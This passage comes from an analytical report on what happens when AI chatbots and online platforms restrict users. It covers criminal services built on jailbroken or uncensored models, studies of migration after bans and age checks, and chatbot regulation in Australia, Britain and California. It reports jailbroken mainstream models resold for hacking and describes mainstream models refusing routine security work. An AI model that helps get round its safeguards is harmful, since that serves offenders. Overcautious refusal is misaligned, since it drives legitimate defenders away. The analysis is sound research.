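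Later services were also reported to run on mainstream commercial models. DIG AI's developer said that it ran on ChatGPT Turbo, according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI*. Kriminal.ai promised "no filters, no guardrails", but the security firm ThreatDown found that it rented access to Grok (SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026)). *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

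Four of these six services relied on a mainstream company's closed model and two on open-weight models. The sample is small and favours services that researchers could trace, and the only evidence for which model DIG AI uses is its creator's word. The difference matters for stopping these services, because xAI can cut off Kriminal.ai if it finds the account, as OpenAI cut off Janitor AI, but Mistral can't switch off a copy of Mixtral on a criminal's server.

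Luciferus belongs to the second kind. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on August 24, 2026. The seller presented Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. A jailbreak stops working when the company fixes the weakness it exploits, and a service built on a model without safeguards avoids that problem. Jailbreaks that kept failing also gave Character.AI users a reason to leave.

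The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum but $22 to about $47 on the service's own website, a difference Sophos couldn't explain. When its researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, they got source code and an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code to see whether it worked. It isn't known how many people have bought Luciferus.

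### A weaker tool for a determined user

If a determined criminal can always find a model that answers, how much a filter on ChatGPT or Claude achieves against that person depends on how good the alternative is. With companion chatbots, the worry was that users would migrate to a platform that might be worse for them. Here the user is the one doing the harm, so a worse service benefits everyone else.

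Let m be the share of would-be offenders who move to an uncensored model when a mainstream one refuses, and suppose that the rest give up. Let p_0 be the chance that an offender succeeds with the mainstream model's help, and p_m the chance with the uncensored one. If a success does the same damage either way, the share of damage that remains after the filter is

m × p_m / p_0

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of offenders blocked by a filter move to an uncensored model, and that they are half as likely to succeed with it as they would have been with the original model unfiltered. The filter would then prevent 60% of the damage, even though most offenders switched tools. If the two models were equally good, it would prevent only 20%.

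The result therefore depends heavily on the gap in ability, and direct measurements of it are scarce. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more skilled. In OpenUncensored's own test of its altered Qwen4-35B, the model refused one of 100 harmful prompts and fully answered 66. The other 33 got neither a refusal nor a complete answer. Many uncensored models are also small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the uploads had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop.

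George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models" (quoted by Stokel-Walker). His company sells protection against the attacks he was warning about, and he gave no measurement in the remarks Stokel-Walker quotes. He may still be right about many tasks, such as writing phishing emails, that don't require the best model.

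Criminals' purchases suggest that at least some of them still consider mainstream models better than uncensored ones. Trim chose to build on Claude, and Kriminal.ai rented Grok, though both could have used a free model that never refuses. The security firm Trellix saw a forum user buying stolen Claude sessions in bulk, according to a repost by Red Sky Alliance. There would have been less reason to go to this trouble if uncensored models had been just as good. Convenience may be part of the explanation, since a rented model needs no expensive hardware.

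Luciferus costs about as much per month as a restaurant meal, and Venice costs less, so price deters hardly anyone. The remaining obstacles are time, technical skill and the risk of being scammed. These matter most to beginners, because an experienced hacker can set up a free model in an evening.

### Delay and detection

Even if uncensored models eventually match today's mainstream ones, the filter buys time. Suppose that a new mainstream model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and that uncensored models learn to do so L months later. If defenders fix a fraction f of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open when criminals get the ability is

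(1 − f)^L

If f, the share of open flaws fixed each month, is 20% (an invented figure), a lag of six months leaves 26% of the flaws open and a lag of three months leaves 51%. Halving the lag therefore roughly doubles the number of flaws criminals can attack. The delay helps only if people fix flaws in the meantime. According to Wright, OpenAI announced after the discovery of the PHP flaws that it would lead a global effort to find similar ones. This kind of work has to happen before uncensored models catch up.

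A filter that drives offenders away also makes them harder for the company to detect. A person who tries to get malware from ChatGPT or Claude leaves a record with a company that looks for such attempts and can close the account, while a person using a downloaded model leaves no such record. Companies similarly lose sight of suicidal users who move to small companion sites. Paid services such as Luciferus are a little more visible because sellers have to advertise, and researchers from Sophos and ThreatDown found them by reading the advertisements and testing the products.

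Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes criminals using uncensored models, custom-built ones and jailbroken mainstream ones. Since they combine these, criminals who adopt an unfiltered model don't necessarily stop using filtered ones. Someone might draft phishing emails on a free uncensored model and save a stolen Claude account for harder work. In that case the filter still limits the most capable tool, where a limit does the most good.

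### Security workers and vetted access

Many people whose requests trigger security filters are trying to prevent attacks. A tester hired to break into a company's systems uses much the same tools as an attacker, and their requests can look identical. In the GlobeBench test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused most of the items about code. OpenUncensored suggests that mainstream models sometimes refuse routine tasks involving security tools, sensitive files or the automated collection of web data, and that these refusals prompt developers to switch.

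That is a seller's explanation of its own sales, and because the seller doesn't store prompts, it can't check what its customers were refused elsewhere or what they do now. But the explanation is plausible. If it is right, defenders who migrate get a weaker model, just as criminals do, and lose part of the head start that the delay was meant to give them. Their business also helps pay for services that criminals can use.

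Companies have tried to avoid this by giving vetted users fuller access. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Those that Anthropic approves don't have to switch to a weaker model to avoid refusals.

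If the vetting works, vetted access gives criminals nothing, so it doesn't change m or p_m in the formula for the damage that remains after a filter. It raises f in the formula for the share of flaws still open, because defenders can use the best model to find and fix flaws. It is therefore a better answer to over-refusal than loosening the filter for everyone, at least for organisations that qualify.

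The scheme suits other users less well. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a freelance tester may have no organisation to apply through, and a developer who needs one blocked task done by evening won't wait for approval. They can use an uncensored model immediately, without applying. More people will do so if a company takes longer to approve them.

Vetted accounts are also a target for thieves, because someone who buys stolen Claude sessions in bulk would presumably pay more for one with fewer restrictions. But unlike the publisher of a downloaded model, Anthropic can watch for unusual use of a vetted account and close it.

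## Where displacement has been measured

Nobody has compared chatbot users who met a new restriction with similar users who didn't and counted where each group went. There is no count even of where Character.AI's banned teenagers went. Researchers have come closer with three other restrictions: Italy's block of ChatGPT, American laws that require age checks on pornography sites, and Reddit's bans of two hostile communities. The studies of Italy and the American laws compare places with and without the restriction. The Reddit study only follows the communities from before the ban to after it, so other events could explain part of the change.

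### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded. It shut out everyone in the country, whatever they wanted to ask, so it was more like a mass closure of accounts than a content filter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined whether Italians tried to get around Italy's ChatGPT ban, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. The researchers collected daily figures on Google searches about VPNs in 25 European Union countries. They used a method called synthetic control, which combines data from countries without the ban into an artificial comparison that closely matches Italy before the ban. The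 estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than in the comparison, on a scale where 100 is the country's highest level in the period. The gap closed over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while use of the network's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

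The study also measured the work output of 8,193 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software on a given day is normally about 2.4%. In Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost time finding a way around the block and then went back to using ChatGPT.

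The timing fits that explanation, but the evidence for lost output is weak. Three other measures of the same developers' activity showed no significant change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. The recovery could also mean that people managed without ChatGPT or switched to a rival. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but the 2023 study didn't measure the use of either. The 2023 study shows that many people quickly looked for a way back to ChatGPT, but not how many found one.

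### Searches after the age-check laws

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring sites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults. More than 20 other states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, a large Czech rival, ignored the laws.

In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used synthetic control to compare Google searches in states with age-verification laws to searches in states without them. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis later. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*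 (2025), reported 3,200 estimates based on different reasonable choices of analysis. The direction of the change was the same in at least 98% of them for the two sites and in 81% for VPNs.

The percentage changes for the two sites were similar in size, but Pornhub started with about 300 searches for every 100 for XVideos. After a law, Pornhub lost 153 of those searches and XVideos gained 48. XVideos therefore gained about a third as many searches as Pornhub lost, and the total for the two sites fell by about a quarter. Together they had only about 40% of the market, so some of the missing searches may have gone to other sites.

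Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. People who know a site's address don't need to search for it, and some who search have only read about the block in the news. Someone using a VPN may appear to be in another state, so their searches disappear from the home state's figures as if they had quit. Worldwide, weekly searches for both sites tracked visits closely, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but that relationship might not hold when a law gives people a reason to hide their location. Google's figures don't include users' ages, so they can't show whether the laws kept minors away.

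### The same laws, measured in minutes

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided much of this problem by following individual devices. They used browsing records from about 550,000 computers, phones and tablets whose owners had agreed to tracking by Comscore, a media research company. Comscore uses the owner's details to locate each device, so a visit through a VPN still counts in the right state. The researchers compared devices in 15 states that had introduced age checks with devices in states where Pornhub had not yet shut down.

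The table shows what had happened by the second month after a shutdown to the time people used to spend on the 25 largest pornography sites. The last column covers only the sites that restricted access.

| What happened to the time | Share of all time | Share of time on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 49% | – |
| Stayed on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 31% | 59% |
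| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 10% | 21% |

Getting around the block was therefore almost three times as common as moving to other sites. The search data had suggested a fall in demand for Pornhub but couldn't distinguish people who quit from those who used a VPN. Brown and colleagues didn't observe VPN use directly either. They inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites, though people may have spent a little of that time reading the block notice.

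Nearly all the time that users shifted went to XVideos and XNXX, the two biggest sites that ignored the law. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. This is some evidence against the fear that restrictions send people to the worst sites, at least when a large, familiar alternative is still available.

These shares also show how much worse a receiving platform can be before a restriction backfires. People who evade it carry on as before, so they don't affect the answer. Let q be the share of time that stops, m the share that moves, and r the harm of an hour on the new service relative to an hour on the old one. Total exposure falls as long as

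r < 1 + q/m

Here q and m are equal, so an hour on the new service could be up to twice as harmful without raising total exposure. In the safety test of 16 character platforms, the average platform gave unsafe answers 3.7 times as often as the average general model, but at most 1.7 times as often as Character.AI. Nobody knows whether chatbot users divide in the same way, but if they did, driving them from a general assistant to an average character platform would raise total exposure, while driving them there from Character.AI would lower it.

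The Comscore panel contains only adults, although the laws were meant for minors, and it misses private browsing windows, where much of this viewing may take place. The indirect evidence about teenagers is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in households without children. Total time on pornography sites fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined.

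### Two Reddit communities on their own websites

In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum of self-described involuntary celibates with anti-feminist views. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting there. Each community's leaders set up a separate website and organised the move to it. Members couldn't use a VPN to get around these restrictions, because the forums had closed or become inactive.

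For *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues collected more than six million posts and comments from the 120 days before and the 120 days after each restriction.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts posting on Reddit before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Accounts posting on the new site after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Average posts per account before | 37 | 20 |
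| Average posts per account after | 73 | 181 |

The table gives only an upper limit on how many members moved. Even if every account on the new site belonged to someone who had posted on Reddit in those 120 days, only 48% of r/The_Donald's posters and 13% of r/Incels' had followed. The researchers also found accounts with the same username on both sites, which gives a lower limit of about 11% and 2%. Both limits assume one account per person, and the lower one also assumes that a shared username means the same person. Neither includes people who only read.

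Posts per account jumped on the new sites mainly because the casual members did not move. The members with matching usernames had been far more active than average on Reddit, with 127 posts each on r/The_Donald and 320 on r/Incels. After the move, a typical member of this group posted about 43% less on the Trump site and 31% less on the incel site.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the restrictions reduced activity. Projecting each forum's earlier trend forward, they estimate an immediate drop in daily posts equal to 55% of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. But over the whole period, posts by the Trump community fell by only about 10%, from 2.95 million to 2.67 million, and posts by the incel community rose from 358,000 to 411,000. These totals include some days with missing or spam-like data that the researchers excluded from their model, and the protests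 after the killing of George Floyd may have increased posts on the Trump site. Even so, the evidence that fewer people took part is much stronger than the evidence that the communities posted less.

The researchers used software to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as "leftists" or "feminism". On the Trump site, the share of these posts that were toxic rose by 42% relative to its earlier level, then began to decline. On the incel site, it didn't change significantly. If the rise on the Trump site had lasted and applied to all posts, it would have outweighed the 10% fall in the number of posts, and about half as many people would have produced more toxic posts in total than before.

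### What later studies of bans found

Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, studied two other Reddit bans, after which many members went to Voat, a similar site with almost no moderation. They estimate that 20% of the members of r/GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Reddit entirely for Voat, compared with 4% of the members of r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked fat people. 65% of r/FatPeopleHate members stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat, compared with 30% of r/GreatAwakening members. The researchers suggest that r/GreatAwakening was part of its members' identity, while r/FatPeopleHate was a casual pastime.

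These estimates are based on matched usernames and the unusual number of new Voat accounts after each ban, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than either percentage. The members who moved generally posted less than before, as did those in Horta Ribeiro's study. But the toxic share of their comments rose from 28% to 36% in the QAnon group and from 25% to 35% in the other group.

How much users talk about leaving a platform is a poor guide to how many leave. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, compared activity on Voat's counterpart to r/FatPeopleHate in the 90 days before and after Reddit banned the subreddit. Posts and comments rose from 180 to 46,750, while the share that mentioned moving fell from 3.8% to 0.6%.

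Other studies suggest that counting movers over a few months can miss some of the harm. The websites that replaced r/Incels later grew rapidly, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), so four months may have been too short. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) followed people who used both Reddit and a banned community's new site. After the ban, they became more toxic on Reddit, by an average of 68% for r/The_Donald and 20% for r/Incels. Research cited in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that when Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a lightly moderated social network, its users didn't reduce their total use of such platforms, so almost all of the activity seems to have moved elsewhere.

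### How far this applies to chatbots

The pornography and Reddit studies both found that some people moved elsewhere and others gave up. The Italian study can't confirm that pattern, because it recorded only attempts at evasion and a brief loss of output. The only evidence that a small, committed group accounts for most of the movement comes from the Reddit study.

The pornography figures suggest checking first whether users evaded the restriction. When people could do that and stay on the site they knew, the site retained most of their viewing time. Character.AI's teenagers could easily evade the restriction by giving a false date of birth. If they behaved like the adults in the Comscore panel, more of them lied about their age than moved to a site such as OpenCharacter.

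All three restrictions shut people out of a whole service or community, whereas many chatbot filters block only some replies. A closer parallel is *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. Making offensive posts less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read or wrote. A mild filter may therefore cause little migration. But a chatbot's refusal denies users something they have just asked for, whereas few Nextdoor users had gone there to read offensive posts.

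Attachment to a single companion weakens the comparison further. A user can easily replace one pornography site with another, but no rival of Replika had the partner that a subscriber had talked to for a year. That could make users more likely to give up, or more determined to rebuild the companion elsewhere, as some GPT-4o users did. The contrast between the two groups on Voat suggests that stronger attachment leads to more migration, although those members were attached to a community and could move together.

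A chatbot user can switch platforms without anyone else moving. A new forum is dull until enough people join, which probably helped keep casual members away from the sites that replaced r/The_Donald and r/Incels. The first user of a companion app can have a full conversation, often for free, so more people will probably try one. Many may not stay, though. XVideos was also free, and only about a fifth of the time people had spent on restricted sites moved to it and similar sites.

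Chatbot conversations are also private. Banning a forum can reduce harm to outsiders even if the remaining members behave worse, because a smaller forum has fewer readers to recruit or offend. That benefit largely disappears with companion chatbots, whose replies mostly affect the person reading them. Because the conversations are private, researchers can't use the methods that worked on Reddit, where anyone could match usernames and score the posts. A browsing panel could record how many minutes someone spent on Character.AI before a restriction and on Janitor AI after it, but not what either chatbot said.

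## Rules that reach the less restricted services

When American states required age checks on pornography sites, nearly all the viewing time that moved elsewhere went to two large sites that ignored the law. If those sites had checked ages too, users would have had less reason to switch. Similarly, a filter on one chatbot should lose less of its benefit if the alternatives have to follow similar rules. Australia has written such rules for companion chatbots. The United Kingdom covers some chatbots and is still deciding how to cover the rest.

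### Australia questions four companion services

On October 16, 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. The notices required the companies to explain how they had protected children from July to September that year, but didn't order them to change anything. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers.

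None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age. Chub AI also had no tools for checking what its models wrote, and instead picked models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

The regulator also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. The table shows their use of each service, the company's safety staff, and what the company did next.

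| Service | Children who had ever used it | Trust and safety staff | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Added age checks, ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | 0 | Blocked the whole country |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 0 | Promised further age checks |

About 8% of the children had used a companion app, so roughly five in eight of them had used Character.AI. A regulator can therefore affect most young users of these apps by dealing with one company. But many more children confide in general assistants. Of the 79% who had used either kind of chatbot, 54% had done so for advice, to talk about their feelings or for similar purposes. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed, so rules for companion apps alone would miss most of these conversations.

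The notices probably don't explain all the changes in the table. Character.AI was already facing American lawsuits when it barred minors from open-ended chat, and it applied the ban worldwide. Chub AI blocked access from Australia on October 1, two weeks before the date of its notice, though eSafety links the decision to its contact with the company about protecting children. Chai's case is the clearest sign that Australian law made a difference. The company told eSafety that it no longer offered free chat in Australia as of March 8, 2026, the day before new industry codes took effect.

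However, a subscription isn't an age check, because it keeps out children who can't pay and adults who don't want to. Nomi had only made a promise. The regulator also didn't test any of the companies' claims.

Before Chub AI blocked Australia, Australians who searched for some of its characters got a message that ended "Please use a VPN". Anyone who took that advice could also have got past the later block. This kind of evasion was also common after the American age-check laws. eSafety considers Chub AI's withdrawal a positive development, and it probably deters casual visitors. But nobody has counted how many Australians still use the site, and Australia's rules don't protect those who use it.

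### Australia's codes and its duty of care

Industry groups drafted the Age-Restricted Material Codes, and the regulator registered them, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Most of the codes took effect on March 9, 2026. A companion chatbot must either stop producing sexually explicit and similar material or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

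A company that chooses the age check can keep offering adults the content they came for. That should cause less migration than filtering the content for everyone, provided adults are willing to take the check.

On November 25, 2026, Australia's parliament added a broader duty of care for online services. The law raises penalties to 5% of global revenue and aims to let people sue social media companies over harm caused by a platform's design, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). Low-risk small businesses are exempt. The communications minister gave a café and a bookkeeper as examples, so a small site for sexual role play presumably wouldn't be exempt.

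The lower house had also amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports. The amendment did not ban children from using chatbots. Critics still accused the government of creating an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

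### Which chatbots Britain's law covers

Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, passed in 2023. Whether the act applies to a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the act covers a chatbot that searches the internet, lets users share content with one another or produces pornography. The act generally doesn't cover one that writes replies from its own model and doesn't let users share them. A character platform with a public catalogue of user-written characters therefore probably falls under the act. A companion app like Nomi, whose users can't share their characters, may fall outside it unless it produces pornography, even though a lonely teenager could become just as attached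 to it.

The gap became obvious in early 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images people had made with Grok but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The act lets ministers extend the online safety rules to other AI services.

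The UK government has not yet extended its rules to the less restricted services. On December 8, 2026, it began consulting on which services to include and what to require of them, according to the culture and media department's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and regulations are due later that year.

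The new power also covers only illegal content. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's charity 5Rights, criticised it in the House of Lords as very broad but lacking in substance. *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records her objection that the amendment didn't define a chatbot and left a child who had been "entrapped" by one with nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints. MPs later rejected proposals to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

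Emotional dependence, one of the main worries about Character.AI, isn't illegal content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, a second law from April 2026, may be more useful here. It lets ministers require services to keep out children below a set age or to limit features and screen time. Stephenson Harwood expects that rules under the act could affect chatbots directly, but ministers have not yet written them.

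### What enforcement has achieved

Ofcom has opened one investigation into a dedicated companion service, the character site Joi.com. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) dates the case to January 15, 2026, and says it began over concerns that the owner, Novi, lacked highly effective age checks and hadn't properly assessed whether children were likely to use the site. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts Joi.com's monthly users at nearly 6.5 million worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. The case was still open in June.

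Pornography sites give a better idea of what enforcement can do, because Ofcom has had longer to act against them. Before age checks became compulsory for sites with user-uploaded pornography in July 2025, thousands of sites committed to introducing them instead of blocking British users (Ofcom, 2025). In the American states, Pornhub had mostly chosen to block users. Safeline reports that Ofcom later fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate checks and £50,000 for failing to answer questions. By early 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one to an AI site that makes fake nude images (Green, *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*).

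Ofcom took nine months to conclude a case against Fapello, a pornography site, and more than a year to conclude one against another, Xgroovy, whereas Seewa AI took three weeks to build.

It is also unclear how much the rules have changed what children see. At a hearing in November 2026, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the act's child safety duties began. That result covers online services in general, so it provides little evidence about chatbots, and the act won't be fully in force until mid-2027. Still, it is a reason not to treat a company's new age check as proof that children are safer.

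### California's duties toward minors

California took a different approach in September 2026, with a law that regulates conversations as well as access. It requires time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and safety plans, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents and could be liable for failing to act. The law builds on the state's earlier chatbot rules.

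A parental alert could save a child's life, but it could also give teenagers a reason to move to a service that ignores the law if they don't want their parents to know. It is too early to tell how migration will be affected, which will depend on how many companion services outside California comply.

### App stores and card companies

Private companies can also restrict chatbots. Apple announced in February 2026 that it would tighten age checks for adult-rated apps in Australia, where its store had applied them only if parental controls were on. Australian app stores had until September 9 to add such checks. One check by a store can cover apps from hundreds of small developers, who then don't need to collect identity documents themselves.

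But a store controls only the apps it distributes. Apple has removed SpicyChat and Talkie from its App Store, but people can still use both on the web, where SpicyChat is one of the most visited character platforms.

Visa and Mastercard also set conditions for businesses that sell adult content, and a site that depends on subscriptions could lose most of its income if it broke them. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving a site. Losing payment services can reduce a site's income even if users get past a national block with a VPN.

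Free sites are much harder to reach through card companies, and paid ones may turn to cryptocurrency. Seewa AI was earning only about $100 a month, so losing card payments might not have changed its developer's plans. Card companies also have commercial reasons to avoid controversy, so they could cut off lawful erotica for adults along with illegal material.

### One-person sites and models at home

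The British and Australian rules can apply to a site run by one person, but finding and punishing its owner is difficult. The largest possible British fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with almost no money can't pay anything close to that. Let G be what a company gains each year by skipping age checks, p the yearly chance of a fine, F the fine and A the most that the company could pay. If it cares only about money, skipping the checks pays when

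G > p × min(F, A)

Suppose a company gains £50,000 a year this way and has a 20% chance of a £1 million fine. If it can pay the fine, the expected cost is £200,000, so it should introduce checks. If it has only £20,000 to lose, the expected cost is £4,000, so it does better by ignoring the law. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why regulators may succeed with a firm like Chai and fail with the small developers who recruited Character.AI's banned teenagers. The right to sue has the same weakness, since lawyers seldom pursue a defendant who has nothing.

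A model on someone's own computer has no operator to fine, and Britain's new power wouldn't cover it because that power applies to internet services. Regulators could act against websites that distribute uncensored models, but not against copies people have already downloaded. The Crime and Policing Act also makes it a crime to create, adapt or supply software for making fake nudes. That offence could be used against a British developer who publishes such a model for others to run at home, but not against an anonymous developer abroad.

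### Removing the reward for being lax

Despite these gaps, rules that cover a whole market reduce what a company gains from weak protections. AICHIKI's developer expected stronger age checks to drive users away. That fear is reasonable if rivals don't check ages, but if most of them have to, users have fewer places to go and the company loses fewer of them. This may help explain why so many pornography sites accepted Britain's rules at the same time.

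The formula for net exposure shows how much rules can achieve when they cover only some of the less restricted services. In the first example, the filter helped only if fewer than 50% of users moved. If half of the movers instead choose services that follow new rules, where exposure is 0.25 rather than 0.65, the average for movers falls to 0.45. The filter then helps as long as fewer than 83% of users move.

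Opponents argue that the rules will push the remaining movers to even worse services. Let r be the share of movers on services that follow the rules. The movers as a group are worse off than without the rules only if exposure on the other services rises above

(0.65 − 0.25r) / (1 − r)

The larger the share of the market the rules cover (r), the worse the unregulated services would have to be to cancel the rules' benefit. When r is 0.5, the limit is 1.05, which is about 60% worse than before. When r is 0.8, the limit is 2.25. However, some users will leave services that comply, which lowers r.

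Viewers in the American states did not shift to obscure pornography sites, but this is only partly reassuring because they could still turn to XVideos. Market-wide rules are meant to remove that option, and nobody knows whether users would then give up or look for something more obscure. Chatbot users can also replace the service entirely by running an uncensored model at home, an option that pornography viewers lacked.

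### The cost to small firms and to privacy

Compliance is easier for large companies. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, while Nomi had seven employees in total. OpenAI, which supported California's law, can spread the cost of a parental alert system over hundreds of millions of users, but a two-person company can't. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that Britain would probably need tailored rules for chatbots, which would add complexity to an act he already considers too prescriptive.

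This is a good argument for simple rules but a weaker one for exempting small firms, because some of the failures the Australian regulator found had little to do with size. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt, though a link to a crisis line costs almost nothing. Large companies aren't reliably safer either, as Grok's results in the test with simulated suicidal users showed.

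The privacy objection is harder to answer because a service can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults as well. Everyone who wants a sexual or romantic chatbot may therefore have to prove their age. Australia's codes require the checks to comply with privacy law, and the services manage them rather than the government, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. This keeps the records out of the state's hands, but users may have to trust a companion company with an identity document. In a breach like Muah.AI's, a leaked passport would confirm a user's identity.

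An app store or specialist firm could instead confirm that a user is an adult without passing on a name, so a careless site would have less to leak. But the firm doing the check might still learn which adults use less restricted services. Age estimates based on a person's chats don't require identity documents, but they do require software to analyse conversations that users want to keep private.

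Some adults will refuse all of these checks. They can still find a site that doesn't ask for their age, but its developer may be able to read everything they write.
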